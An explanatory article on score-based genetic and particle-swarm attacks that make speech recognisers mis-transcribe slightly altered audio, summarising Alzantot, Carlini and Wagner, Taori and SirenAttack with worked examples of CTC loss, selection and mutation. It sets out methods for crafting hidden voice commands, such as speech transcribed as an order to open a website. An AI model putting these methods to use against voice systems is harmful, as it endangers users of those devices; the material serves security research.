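# Genetic-algorithm attacks on speech recognition systems that use only the target's prediction scores

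## What does it mean to attack a speech recogniser through its scores?

An automatic speech recogniser is a program that turns recorded speech into text or into one of a small set of commands. Modern recognisers use neural networks, and researchers have known since 2013 that small, deliberate changes to an input can make these networks give wrong answers. In an attack on a speech recogniser, a person still hears the altered recording as the original sentence, but the recogniser outputs something else.

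A genetic attack finds such a recording by trial and error. The attacker submits many slightly noisy copies of the original, reads the scores the model returns for each, recombines the copies with the best scores, and repeats. The attacker does not need access to the network's internals.

### From a recording to a transcript

A digital recording is a list of numbers called samples. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses audio with 16,000 samples a second, each a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767 (a signed 16-bit integer). An attacker can therefore adjust 80,000 numbers in a five-second sentence.

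Most recognisers first convert these samples into features that describe which frequencies are present from moment to moment. Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) are probably the most popular kind, according to Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications*. Zhan, Tan and colleagues (2022) list the steps for computing them in *Adversarial Example Attacks against ASR Systems*. The program boosts the high frequencies, whose energy decays fast, and cuts the waveform into 25-millisecond frames, short enough for the sound within each to stay roughly constant. It multiplies each frame by a window function, because an abrupt cut would leak energy into neighbouring frequencies. A Fourier transform then finds the strength of each frequency in the frame. A bank of filters modelled on human hearing (the mel filters)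 combines these strengths into bands, and an inverse transform yields the coefficients.

The neural network processes the frames in order. DeepSpeech, a recogniser that Baidu designed and Mozilla released as open-source software, processes 50 frames a second. For each frame, it outputs a probability for each of 28 symbols: the letters a to z, the space, and a special blank symbol, written ε. These frame probabilities are the scores that matter in an attack on a speech-to-text system. A five-second recording produces 7,000 of them.

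A decoder converts this table of probabilities into text. The simplest method, greedy decoding, takes the most probable character in each frame, merges adjacent repeats and then deletes the blanks, so the sequence a a b ε ε b becomes "abb". Without the blanks between them, the two b's would merge into one. Many frame sequences can produce the same phrase, and the phrase's probability is the sum of theirs. The CTC loss, a standard training measure, is minus the logarithm of that sum. Beam search is more thorough than greedy decoding because it follows many sequences at once and looks for the phrase with the highest total probability. The choice of decoder can decide whether an attack works. When Carlini and Wagner tuned recordings against greedy decoding, beam search often transcribed the same recordings as phrases that were close to the target but not identical.

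Huynh and colleagues describe two other kinds of recogniser. Older systems chain three separately trained models, for sounds, pronunciation and word order, while newer attention-based systems produce text step by step, with each step depending on the text so far. An attention-based model gives scores for successive pieces of text rather than for frames of audio, so an attack built on frame probabilities would need changes to work on it.

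A keyword classifier is much simpler. *Did you hear that?* (Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava, 2018) attacks one that takes a one-second clip of a single word and returns a probability for each of K labels, such as "yes", "no" and "stop". The classifier is a function f from recordings to [0,1]^K, and its answer is the label with the highest probability. It has no decoder and can only output labels from this list.

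*Weighted-Sampling Audio Adversarial Example Attack* (2019) divides attacks into speech-to-label and speech-to-text, and considers speech-to-label attacks of limited practical use because the attacker can only choose among existing labels. A speech-to-text system has no fixed set of labels. DeepSpeech can output up to 50 characters per second of audio, and the number of possible phrases grows exponentially with length. In *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems*, Taori, Kamsetty and colleagues (2018) give this as the reason to expect lower success rates than on images, where a classifier has perhaps a few hundred classes.

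### Adversarial examples, targeted and untargeted

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model gives a wrong output. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), includes closeness to the original in its definition, and this closeness separates adversarial recordings from other attacks on voice systems. Alzantot and colleagues mention two such attacks, ultrasonic commands, which a microphone picks up but people cannot hear, and "hidden voice commands", which are garbled noises that a device interprets as an instruction but people cannot understand. A listener may well grow suspicious of a garbled noise, whereas an adversarial example should sound like an ordinary recording of something harmless.

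In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses in advance which wrong output the recogniser should produce. Zhan and colleagues give the example of a recording of "Accelerate!" that the recogniser transcribes as "Decelerate!". An untargeted attack needs only some error, which is easy to cause in transcription. Carlini and Wagner point out that making a system write "sentense" for "sentence" counts as an error but does little for an adversary. A targeted attack has to produce one particular transcript out of an enormous number of wrong ones, so a success rate means little unless the reader knows which kind of attack it describes.

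### What the attacker can see

An attacker with white-box access knows the model's weights and can compute the gradient, which gives the direction to move each sample in the recording and how much the loss will change as a result. One backward pass through the network computes this for all 80,000 samples.

Alzantot and colleagues turned to genetic search partly because they believed that the MFCC step blocked gradients, even for a white-box attacker. Within the year, Carlini and Wagner showed otherwise by differentiating through the whole chain, including the MFCC step, and their attack succeeded on every pair of recording and target phrase that they tried. Genetic search is therefore of interest for the narrower reason that it works for an attacker who lacks the model's weights and so cannot compute gradients.

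An attacker with score-only access can submit audio and read the numerical scores or probabilities that the recogniser returns. Under decision-only access, each query returns only a label or a transcript. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) draws this distinction and explicitly counts a transcribed sentence as a decision. It also describes transfer attacks, in which the attacker trains a substitute model, attacks it with full access and hopes that the result also fools the target.

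Much of the literature uses "black box" for both score-only and decision-only access, and the usage is a steady source of confusion:

- The black box of Alzantot and colleagues returns a probability for every label.
- Taori and colleagues apply the term to an attacker with "the logits or outputs" (logits are the raw scores that a network produces before it converts them to probabilities). Their experiments use the logits, although they concede that a real adversary would usually get only text.
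- Khare, Aralikatte and Mani (2018), in *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems using Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization*, restrict the term to input-output pairs and call the attack of Taori and colleagues "grey-box" at best.
- For Biolková and Nguyen (2022), in *Neural Predictor for Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition*, a black-box attacker sees transcripts and nothing more.
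- Zhan and colleagues include both a bare recognition result and a list of the top confidence values.

"Grey box" is also ambiguous, since NIST uses it for other kinds of partial knowledge, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its parameters. One "black-box" attacker may receive thousands of numbers per query and another a single sentence, so their success rates should not be compared directly. With the terms "score-only" and "decision-only", readers at least know what the target returns.

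### How a genetic algorithm searches

A genetic algorithm is a general optimisation method whose terminology comes from natural selection. It keeps a population of candidate solutions, here altered copies of one recording, and improves them in rounds called generations. The attacker creates the first copies by adding a little random noise to the original, then sends each copy to the model and uses the returned scores to compute a single number, the candidate's fitness. For a keyword classifier, the fitness can be the probability of the target word.

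Selection decides which candidates become parents. In one common scheme, roulette-wheel selection, candidate i with fitness f_i has the probability

p_i = f_i / (f_1 + f_2 + … + f_N)

of being chosen from a population of N. Better candidates breed more often, and a weak one still has some chance, which keeps variety in the population. Crossover combines two parents into a child. Taori and colleagues take about half the samples from each parent, while Khare and colleagues form weighted averages of the two recordings. Crossover by itself can only rearrange or blend noise that the population already contains, so mutation adds fresh random noise to a small share of the child's samples. Without mutation the candidates grow alike and the search stalls. The children form the next generation, sometimes alongside the best of their parents, and the loop runs until a candidate produces the target or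 the attacker reaches a preset number of generations. Since every new candidate costs one query, the bill is roughly the population size times the number of generations.

This loop uses no derivatives. The algorithm only needs a fitness value for each candidate so that it can select some over others, so it works whether an MFCC step, a recurrent network or something entirely unknown lies between the audio and that value. The drawback is that the noise is undirected. A gradient would give a direction for each audio sample, but a fitness value rates all the changes in a recording together, without separating the helpful ones from the harmful ones.

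Graded scores help the attacker a great deal. Suppose a classifier labels a clip "yes" and gives "no", the attacker's target, a probability of 0.010. One noisy copy raises this to 0.013 and another lowers it to 0.008. An attacker who can read the scores will breed from the first copy, and such small gains can accumulate over hundreds of generations. If the attacker sees only labels, all three clips return "yes" and have the same fitness, so selection is random and the search drifts until some copy happens to cross the decision boundary.

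A transcript is more informative than a single label because it can be partly right. Khare and colleagues therefore use the edit distance between the transcript and the target text as a fitness value, which requires no access to probabilities. The measure is coarse, though, because a change to the audio that almost flips a letter does not improve the fitness value. Brendel and colleagues avoid this problem with their Boundary Attack, which they tested on images. It starts from an input that the model already assigns to the target class and moves it step by step towards the original, keeping only the steps that preserve the wrong answer.

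Genetic algorithms are not guaranteed to find the best solution, because a population can settle far from it, on candidates that no small mutation improves. If an attack fails after 500 generations, an adversarial example may still exist nearby. Brendel and colleagues warn more generally that it is often very hard to tell whether an attack failed because the model is robust or because the attack is weak.

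### The attack as an optimisation problem

Let x be the original recording, t the target phrase and M the complete recogniser, decoder included. The attacker looks for a change d, one number for each sample, such that

M(x + d) = t, with d as small as possible,

and with every sample of x + d inside the 16-bit range. Carlini and Wagner state the problem in nearly this form, with the loudness of d as the quantity to minimise.

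The equation is hard to search on because it either holds or fails. Attackers therefore maximise a score s(x + d, t) that rises as the model's output gets closer to the target. For a keyword classifier, s is the probability of the target label, and for a speech-to-text system that outputs frame probabilities, it is the negative CTC loss. The search stops when the original equation holds.

The size of d must be controlled separately, because a search that optimised only s could drown out the speech with noise. Alzantot and colleagues limit the noise by altering only the least significant bits of the samples. Khare and colleagues instead treat acoustic similarity and transcription success as two competing objectives. A candidate ranks high when no other candidate is better on both, and the search produces a set of compromises from which the attacker picks one.

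The basic problem also assumes that the altered file goes straight into the model. Playing it through a loudspeaker in a room and recording it with a microphone would change x + d before the recogniser received it.

### Measuring success and closeness

The strictest measure of success is exact match, which Carlini and Wagner adopt: one misspelling and the attack has failed. Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, gives partial credit. It counts the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. Word error rate (WER) does the same with whole words and divides by the length of the reference:

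WER = (S + D + I) / N,

where S, D and I are the substituted, deleted and inserted words and N is the number of words in the reference text. Insertions have no upper limit, so WER can exceed 1. In an untargeted attack the reference is the original sentence and a high value is good for the attacker; in a targeted attack the reference is the target phrase and the attacker wants zero.

These measures can give very different results for the same attack. Khare and colleagues altered a recording of "follow the instruction here" to make the recogniser return "all of these", but it returned "all of these shapes". The attack fails by exact match, while its edit distance is 7 and its WER is one third. Taori and colleagues convert edit distance into a similarity percentage by dividing it by the length of the original transcript and subtracting the result from one. This attack would score 74% by that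 formula, but 42% if the edit distance were divided by the length of the target instead. For the same edit distance, Taori and colleagues' formula gives a higher percentage when the original transcript is longer.

For closeness between the two recordings, the correlation coefficient compares the shapes of the waveforms and equals 1 when they are identical. Signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares power, in decibels:

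SNR = 10 log₁₀(P_signal / P_noise).

At a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 20 dB, the speech has a hundred times the power of the noise. Carlini and Wagner instead compare the loudest sample of the noise, d, with the loudest sample of the speech, x, also in decibels. Their average of −31 dB means that the noise peaked at about one thirty-fifth of the speech's peak. Zhan and colleagues report the same results as an SNR of 15 to 45 dB, which is not strictly correct because SNR compares average powers rather than peaks.

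Correlation is the less strict of these measures. If the added noise is uncorrelated with the speech, a correlation of 0.98 corresponds to an SNR of only about 14 dB, which means the noise has about 4% of the power of the speech.

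## How did the first genetic attack make a model hear a different word?

In January 2018, Alzantot and colleagues published the first genetic attack on a speech model. Using only a keyword classifier's prediction scores, they tried to change the word it recognized in a one-second clip, for example from "yes" to "no".

### The algorithm

The attacker starts with a clip that the model classifies correctly and a target label, and then follows these steps:

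1. Create a population of copies of the clip, adding random noise to a random subset of the samples in each copy. The noise affects only the 8 least significant bits of a sample.
2. Submit every copy to the model and compute its fitness from the probability of the target label.
3. Take the copy with the highest fitness. If the model's top label for it is the target, stop.
4. Otherwise, convert the fitness values into selection probabilities and use them to draw two parents for each child.
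5. Mix the two parents to make the child (crossover).
6. With a very small probability, add fresh random noise to the child (mutation).
7. Replace the old population with the children and return to step 2. After 500 rounds, count the attack as a failure.

The limit in step 1 keeps the noise quiet. Noise in the lower 8 bits of a sample can shift it by at most 255 on a scale of 65,536 steps, or 0.4% of the range. But the limit is the same for loud and quiet recordings. The largest possible change is 42 dB below the peak of the speech in a clip that fills the 16-bit range, but only 21 dB below it in a clip that peaks at 3,000.

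The published pseudocode replaces even the best recording with its children in each generation, so an unlucky crossover or mutation can undo earlier progress.

For lack of space, Alzantot and colleagues left the population size, mutation rate and other settings to their released code, so the number of queries each success took cannot be worked out from the paper alone. A failed attack uses 500 queries for each member of the population, or 10,000 queries with 20 candidates and 50,000 with 100. The same laboratory later built GenAttack, a genetic attack on image classifiers. An example command in its instructions, reproduced by the open-source software directory Ecosyste.ms, uses a population of 6 and a mutation rate of 0.005. Those values are for images, and the audio settings may be quite different.

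### Selection and temperature

Step 4 uses a softmax, the same function that many classifiers use to produce their probabilities. Candidate i, with fitness f_i, becomes a parent with probability

p_i = exp(f_i / T) / (exp(f_1 / T) + … + exp(f_N / T)),

where N is the population size. The temperature T controls how strongly the selection favours high fitness. Suppose a population has four candidates, and the model gives the target word probabilities of 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.04. With these numbers as fitness values, the selection probabilities at two temperatures are:

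| Candidate | Target score | Chance at T = 0.02 | Chance at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 2% | 17% |
| B | 0.05 | 7% | 23% |
| C | 0.10 | 87% | 38% |
| D | 0.04 | 4% | 21% |

At the lower temperature, C is drawn as a parent most of the time. The pseudocode draws both parents from the same distribution and can draw the same candidate twice, so about 76% of the children have two identical parents. Crossover between identical parents changes nothing, so these children differ from their parent only by rare mutations. The search becomes close to hill climbing, in which the attacker repeatedly makes small random changes to the best recording so far. This is fast while small changes still help. But A, B and D may contain useful noise in parts of the clip where C has none, and most of that noise is lost within a generation or two.

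At the higher temperature, only about 28% of the children have identical parents, and weaker candidates regularly become parents. The population therefore keeps more variety and is less likely to get stuck, but progress is slower because the attacker uses more queries on descendants of recordings that scored badly.

A fixed temperature also makes selection weaker early in the search than later. The softmax depends on the differences between fitness values, which are tiny at the start, when the model gives the target word almost no probability. If all four scores were ten times smaller, a temperature of 0.02 would give selection chances of 21, 24, 31 and 23%, which is not far from equal. As the scores rise and spread out, the same temperature favors the highest-scoring candidates more strongly.

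This would change if the fitness were the logarithm of the target's probability. The selection chances would then depend on the ratios between scores, so dividing every score by ten would have no effect. At T = 1, the formula would reduce to roulette-wheel selection. Alzantot and colleagues say only that the fitness is based on the target label's score, so it is unclear from the paper which behaviour their search had.

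### 4,500 attacks on a keyword classifier

The target was a small convolutional network for spotting keywords, built with Google's TensorFlow software. It classified 90% of clips correctly on Speech Commands, a public collection of 65,000 one-second recordings of single words. Alzantot and colleagues drew 500 clips at random, 50 for each of ten words: "yes", "no", "up", "down", "left", "right", "on", "off", "stop" and "go". They tried to make the network label each clip as each of the other nine words, for a total of 4,500 attacks.

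The attack succeeded in about 3,900 cases (87%). Generating an adversarial example took a median of 37 seconds on a desktop computer with one graphics card. In a listening test, people still chose the original word for 89% of the altered clips. Untargeted attacks succeeded every time, although the paper does not give the number of clips for that result.

The targeted attack's lower success rate, 87% against 100% for the untargeted attack, fits the way the classifier works. Its probabilities sum to one, so any probability that the noise takes away from "yes" must go to other labels. A targeted attack has to make one particular label the most probable, while any label other than "yes" will do for an untargeted attack.

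The 13% of attacks that failed are weak evidence that the model was robust, because Alzantot and colleagues capped the noise and allowed at most 500 rounds. They expected that raising either limit would raise the success rate. However, the model was small and the attacker only had to reach one of a handful of existing labels, so the high success rate leaves open whether the method would work on a larger recogniser or for whole sentences.

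### Were gradients really unavailable?

Alzantot and colleagues believed that the MFCC step blocked gradients, so they suggested that an attacker with white-box access could compute the noise for the MFCC features, which are the network's direct input, and then convert the altered features back into sound. *SirenAttack* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier attack of this type and notes that the conversion added its own noise, which made the audio sound strange.

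The detour is unnecessary, because the MFCC calculation is differentiable. For one frame of audio x, the coefficients m are essentially

m = D log(B |F W x|²),

where W applies the window, F is the Fourier transform, B adds the squared strengths into mel bands and D is the final transform. W, F, B and D are fixed matrices, so their derivatives are simple. Squaring has a derivative everywhere, and the logarithm has one for every positive number. The chain rule combines these derivatives and shows how each coefficient changes with each audio sample. A software library may not supply a gradient for its MFCC routine, but an attacker who has the model can write one.

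Carlini and Wagner did so in the same month, for DeepSpeech. Zhan and colleagues describe a second attack from 2018, by Schönherr and colleagues, that also built the preprocessing into the network so that gradients could pass through it. Carlini and Wagner looked for a change d that minimises

|d|² + c · CTC loss(x + d, t),

where x is now the whole recording, t is the target phrase and c sets the balance between quiet noise and a correct transcript. They also capped the peak loudness of d relative to x. The search began with a generous cap and used gradients to find a d that worked. It then lowered the cap and continued from there, until it found no further solution.

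Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings from Common Voice, Mozilla's public collection of read speech, and chose ten wrong target phrases at random for each. All 1,000 attacks produced exactly the target phrase. Each additional character in the target phrase raised the noise by about 0.1 dB. In one example on their demonstration page, a recording of "without the dataset the article is useless" is transcribed as a voice command to open a website.

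The attack also made DeepSpeech transcribe chosen phrases from five-second clips of classical music that contained no speech. The added noise averaged 20 dB below the music, and the attack ran for up to 20,000 gradient steps instead of 5,000. Suppressing speech was easier than replacing it, and noise more than 45 dB below the original was enough to make DeepSpeech transcribe nothing.

Carlini and Wagner made the noise quieter still by changing the loss. If the target is "ABCD" and the current transcript is "ABCX", the CTC loss can still be lowered by making the A more clearly an A, although only the X needs to change. They fixed an alignment, which assigns one character to each frame, and used a loss for each frame that falls to zero once the required character has the highest score. They also weighted each frame separately so that a few difficult characters did not lead to extra noise on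 the easy ones. The average peak of the noise, relative to that of the speech, fell from −31 to −38 dB, though these recordings worked reliably only with greedy decoding.

Even with gradients, the attack requires a long search. Carlini and Wagner tried taking a single large step in the direction of the gradient's sign, a method that works on images. The CTC loss fell at first but levelled off well before the target phrase appeared. They attribute this failure to the non-linearity of the MFCC step and of DeepSpeech's recurrent layers. The full attack took about an hour per recording on one graphics card, or a few minutes per recording when they ran ten together.

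It would be wrong to set 87% against 100% and conclude that gradients are 13 points better, because the models and the tasks differ.

### What case for genetic search remains?

Genetic search still suits an attacker who has scores but no weights.

*Adjust-free adversarial example generation in speech recognition using evolutionary multi-objective optimization* (Ishida and Ono, 2020) gives another reason to use evolutionary search, which also works when the objective is noisy or has no derivative. Ishida and Ono wanted noise that an attacker could play alongside a spoken word without timing it exactly. They queried the classifier with each candidate noise at nine shifts relative to the speech, up to half a second in either direction. The search minimised three quantities: the average probability of the correct word, the spread of that probability across the shifts, and the distance between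 the MFCC features of the original and altered clips.

Ishida and Ono compared their noise with noise from the method of Alzantot and colleagues, on a keyword classifier with the same 90% accuracy. The earlier method's noise worked when it lined up with the speech, but a small shift weakened it sharply. For six of the ten words, Ishida and Ono's noise kept the correct word's probability below their threshold of 0.49 at every tested shift. Their attack was untargeted, so its task was easier than turning "yes" into "no".

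The result shows that evolutionary search can handle such a goal. An attacker with white-box access could probably pursue it too, since averages and spreads have derivatives. Even a step without a usable gradient doesn't necessarily prevent a white-box attack. To make a recording survive MP3 compression, Carlini and Wagner calculated gradients as if compression left the audio unchanged. The individual steps were probably wrong, but the errors averaged out, and the attack succeeded with about 15 dB more noise. Genetic search is therefore useful mostly when the attacker lacks access to the model's internals.

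### Particle swarms

Particle swarm optimisation, like a genetic algorithm, is a population method that works from scores. Each candidate, called a particle, is a noise pattern with one number for every audio sample. A particle also has a velocity, which is the change the next step will make to each number. Particles move through the space of possible noise patterns rather than breeding or dying out. The algorithm records the best pattern each particle has reached and the best any particle has reached.

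In a conference poster on SirenAttack, a particle swarm attack, Du, Ji and colleagues (2019) give the update rule. With n_i for the noise pattern of particle i, v_i for its velocity, b_i for its own best pattern and g for the best pattern overall, it is

v_i ← w v_i + c₁ r₁ (b_i − n_i) + c₂ r₂ (g − n_i),

n_i ← n_i + v_i.

The first term continues the previous movement, and the other two pull the particle towards its own best pattern and the overall best. The numbers r₁ and r₂ are random, between 0 and 1. Suppose the noise on one audio sample is 40 and its velocity is 10, the particle's own best value there is 60, and the overall best is 100. With w = 0.5, c₁ = c₂ = 1.5, r₁ = 0.4 and r₂ = 0.6, the new velocity is 5 + 12 + 54 = 71, and the noise becomes 111. The particle will now test a value beyond the best known one, which crossover cannot produce by copying samples from two parents.

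Du and colleagues used 25 particles and lowered w from 0.9 to 0.1 during each run, so that the swarm first explored widely and then searched close to its best patterns. An attack had up to 300 runs of 30 iterations each, and the best particle from one run became a starting point for the next. At one query per particle per iteration, an attack could use up to 225,000 queries.

They also used a different measure of fitness. For target label t, the swarm minimises

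max(max_{j≠t} O_j − O_t, 0),

where O_j is the model's confidence in label j. This is the lead of the strongest competing label over the target, and it reaches zero when the target draws level. It has the same form as Carlini and Wagner's loss for a single frame. Du and colleagues tried several measures and found this one the most effective.

A candidate can succeed without having the highest score for the target word. Suppose the target is "no", and the model gives one candidate 0.45 for "yes" and 0.40 for "no". It gives a second candidate 0.30 for "yes" and 0.35 for "no", with the remaining probability spread thinly over other words. The second candidate has already succeeded, because "no" is its highest-scoring word, but the first ranks higher by target score. The genetic algorithm's stopping test checks only the top-ranked candidate, so it would miss the success.

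Du and colleagues attacked 2,000 Speech Commands clips, again with nine targets each. Their targets were a TensorFlow keyword network of the same design and six larger networks, which they had adapted from image recognition:

| Model | Accuracy on normal clips | Attack success | SNR | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword CNN | 96.10% | 95.25% | 22.36 dB | 101 s |
| VGG19 | 91.39% | 88.10% | 18.22 dB | 332 s |
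| DenseNet | 94.93% | 86.90% | 15.34 dB | 458 s |
| ResNet18 | 92.06% | 87.35% | 15.87 dB | 340 s |
| ResNeXt | 94.28% | 90.05% | 17.03 dB | 318 s |
| WideResNet18 | 90.80% | 89.25% | 17.57 dB | 368 s |
| DPN92 | 95.20% | 83.60% | 14.04 dB | 463 s |

The larger networks took longer to attack and needed louder noise, but each resisted at most about one attack in six. Accuracy on normal clips was a poor guide to resistance. Of the two most accurate models, the keyword CNN had the highest attack success rate and DPN92 had the lowest.

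The swarm attack had a 95% success rate on the keyword CNN, compared with 87% for the genetic algorithm, but it was allowed to add more noise. Du and colleagues set their noise limit at 800, apparently in 16-bit steps, whereas the 8-bit rule of Alzantot and colleagues allows at most 255. With a limit of 100 and no more than 100 runs, the swarm attack's success rate was 82%.

The difficulty also depended heavily on the target word. Turning "yes" into "stop" took 10 iterations, while turning "stop" into "yes" took 160. Du and colleagues suggest that the model's predictions may be more robust for some words than for others. Their timings for the keyword CNN support this. Turning any other word into "stop" took 0.1 to 0.3 minutes on average, while turning "yes" into "on" took 4.8 minutes. These differences are not visible in a success rate averaged over all pairs of words.

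Swarm search can also provide the starting point for a gradient attack. With white-box access to DeepSpeech, Du and colleagues used a swarm to find a rough noise pattern, then refined it with gradients. All of these attacks succeeded, taking 26 minutes on average for Common Voice recordings. The combined method reached full success after 79 iterations, compared with 94 for gradients alone, but each swarm iteration evaluates 25 candidates while a gradient iteration evaluates only one.

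A later paper, *Black-Box Audio Adversarial Attack Using Particle Swarm Optimization* (Mun, Seo and colleagues, 2022), reports a 96% success rate with 71% fewer queries than genetic search. *ALIF* (2024) applies particle swarm search to linguistic features instead of individual audio samples.

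## How was the search extended from single words to phrases?

A keyword classifier's probability for the target word can be used directly as the fitness score, but a speech-to-text system doesn't return a probability for a whole phrase like "hello world". The attacker must use the probabilities for each audio frame to calculate how close a recording is to producing the target phrase.

In 2018, Taori and colleagues used the CTC loss for this calculation. Their attack on DeepSpeech runs a genetic algorithm until the transcript nearly matches the target phrase, then estimates gradients to correct the few characters that are still wrong. It produced the exact phrase for 35 of 100 recordings.

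### How the CTC loss scores a phrase

Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) is a method for training a recogniser when nobody has marked where each character occurs in the recordings. It allows for every alignment of a phrase, meaning every sequence of frame symbols that decodes to it. Carlini and Wagner give the probability of a target phrase t as a sum over all its alignments π:

P(t) = Σ_π y₁(π₁) · y₂(π₂) · … · y_n(π_n),

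where n is the number of frames and y_i(π_i) is the model's probability for symbol π_i in frame i. The CTC loss is −ln P(t), so a lower loss means a more probable phrase. Taori and colleagues use the negative loss as the fitness. Calculating it takes the full set of frame probabilities, which is partly why Khare and colleagues call the attack "grey-box".

Suppose a recording has three frames and the target is "ab". The model gives a, b and the blank these probabilities:

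| Frame | a | b | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Five alignments produce "ab". A mutation then changes the last frame to 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5:

| Alignment | Before the mutation | After the mutation |
|---|---|---|
| a a b | 0.054 | 0.072 |
| a b b | 0.054 | 0.072 |
| a b ε | 0.108 | 0.090 |
| a ε b | 0.072 | 0.096 |
| ε a b | 0.027 | 0.036 |
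| Sum, P("ab") | 0.315 | 0.366 |
| CTC loss | 1.155 | 1.005 |
| Greedy transcript | "a" | "a" |

Greedy decoding finds a, ε, ε and returns "a" for both the original and the mutated copy. The edit distance to the target stays at 1, so an attacker who saw only transcripts would have no reason to prefer the mutated copy. But its CTC loss is lower, so the genetic algorithm is more likely to select it as a parent. If further mutations make b more probable than the blank in the last frame, the transcript will change to "ab". In practice, changing one audio sample can affect many frames, because DeepSpeech's recurrent layers carry information along the recording.

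A real recording has too many alignments to list. In a five-second clip of 250 frames, a ten-character target with no doubled letters has about 4 × 10²⁹ of them. Dynamic programming avoids listing them by going through the frames in order and keeping one running total for each position in the target. In the example, after two frames, the sequences that have reached "a" have a total probability of 0.27, those on the blank after it 0.24, and those on "b" 0.18. All of these can have "b" in the last frame, which contributes (0.27 + 0.24 + 0.18) × 0.3 = 0.207. Sequences already on "b" can also end with a blank, which adds 0.18 × 0.6 = 0.108 and gives the same total as before, 0.315.

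The attack can succeed before the loss reaches zero. In an example that Carlini and Wagner plotted, the transcript was correct only when the loss was below 10. A loss of 10 means the model gives the target phrase a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Such an improbable phrase can still be the transcript because the remaining probability is spread over an enormous number of other phrases.

The CTC loss also falls when the model becomes more certain of characters that are already right. Carlini and Wagner replaced it because of this weakness. Suppose another mutation leaves the last frame unchanged and makes the model more certain of the first, with 0.8 for a, 0.05 for b and 0.15 for the blank. The loss falls to 0.923, below the 1.005 in the table, even though greedy decoding already found an a in that frame. Taori and colleagues kept the plain CTC loss, so their genetic algorithm would rank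 this candidate higher.

### One generation of the search

Taori and colleagues used a population of 100, according to their slides for a 2019 workshop. The population starts as identical copies of the original recording, so all the noise in the final recording comes from mutation and from the gradient stage at the end.

In each generation, the ten best candidates become the elite, and the algorithm draws both parents of every child from them. The attack stops when the best candidate's transcript matches the target exactly.

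Taori and colleagues' algorithm discards 90 of every 100 candidates, whereas Alzantot and colleagues' earlier one gives even poor candidates some chance of breeding. Discarding so many speeds up the search but reduces variety. In many genetic algorithms, "elitism" also means copying the best candidates unchanged into the next generation. Taori and colleagues' pseudocode does not do this, so the best recording so far can still be lost, as it can in the earlier attack.

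A softmax converts the scores of the elite candidates into selection probabilities. Each score is the logarithm of the target phrase's probability, so at a temperature of 1 this is roulette-wheel selection on that probability, and small differences in loss have a large effect. If three elite candidates had losses of 40, 41 and 43, their chances of selection would be about 70%, 26% and 4%. When the ten elite losses are several units apart, most children will come from only two or three parents. A higher temperature could have reduced this effect, but Taori and colleagues do not mention using one.

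### Keeping the noise at high frequencies

Taori and colleagues pass the mutation noise through a high-pass filter with a cutoff of 7 kHz. Audio sampled 16,000 times a second can represent frequencies up to 8 kHz, so the filter leaves only the top eighth of the range. Human hearing is less sensitive there than at lower frequencies, and the noise interferes less with the voice. They report that the filter made the altered recordings more similar to the originals, both to the ear and in their measurements, but they give no figures for the attack without it.

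The pseudocode may undo much of this filtering because it adds the filtered noise only to the samples chosen for mutation. The noise's pitch depends on the pattern across neighbouring samples, and keeping a few scattered samples destroys that pattern. If each sample mutates independently with probability p, only a share p of the added noise power keeps the high-frequency shape. The rest, which is 99% at p = 0.01, spreads evenly from 0 to 8 kHz. To keep the noise in the intended band, the program would have to filter it after choosing the samples, and later crossover could still spread it outside that band.

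### Momentum mutation

If a fixed mutation probability p is too high, random noise outweighs the improvements, but if it is too low, the search may never find changes that help only in combination. Suppose two particular samples must change together before the score improves. The chance that a child receives both mutations is one in a million with p = 0.001 and one in ten thousand with p = 0.01. Receiving only one of them doesn't improve a child's score, so that mutation will probably disappear within a few generations.

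Taori and colleagues therefore adjust p in each generation according to how much the best score has changed:

p_new = α · p_old + β / |change in best score|.

Mutations become more frequent when the score barely changes, because the second term is then large, and rarer when the score changes quickly. The constant α controls how much of the old probability carries over, which smooths out sudden jumps.

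The name "momentum" comes from gradient descent, where it means continuing in the direction of recent steps. Momentum mutation carries over only the mutation rate from earlier steps, not a direction, and the noise is still random.

If the score changes by the same amount in every generation, p settles where p_new equals p_old, which gives

p = β / (|change| · (1 − α)).

Taori and colleagues do not give their values for α and β. With α = 0.9 and β = 0.001, chosen here only for illustration, p would settle at these values:

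| Change in best score per generation | Mutation probability |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 100% |

When the best score changes by less than 0.01, the formula gives a "probability" above 1, and this value grows without bound as the change approaches zero. If two successive best scores are equal, the formula divides by zero. The published rule sets no upper limit on p, but in practice the mutation step limits the effect of a large value. It adds noise to a sample whenever a random number between 0 and 1 is below p, so every sample receives noise once p is above 1.

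A large p can still harm the search for many generations, because each update carries most of p forward. With the same illustrative constants, a single score change of 0.0001 would add 10 to p. Even if the score then changed rapidly, p would stay above 1 for about 22 generations. During that time, every child would receive noise on all its samples, and the pseudocode does not keep the best candidates unmutated. A simple cap on p would prevent this.

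Because the formula uses an absolute value, a sharp fall in the best score reduces mutation as much as a sharp rise does, even though a fall suggests that the search is going wrong.

Taori and colleagues write that momentum mutation increased exploration at the beginning of the search and reduced it at the end, but the formula does not guarantee this. Late in the search the loss is low, so improvements are likely to be small, and small improvements raise p. They also say that the search converges faster with this rule than with a constant probability, but again give no figures for comparison.

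### From "and you know it" to "hello world"

The workshop slides of Taori and colleagues list the transcripts from one attack, which started from "and you know it" and targeted "hello world". The transcript first shrank through "nd he now" and "d he now" to "e now". It then grew through "a eloed", "elorld" and "heloworld" to "hello world". Taori and colleagues credit momentum mutation with encouraging the search to first make the recording resemble silence and then build up the target.

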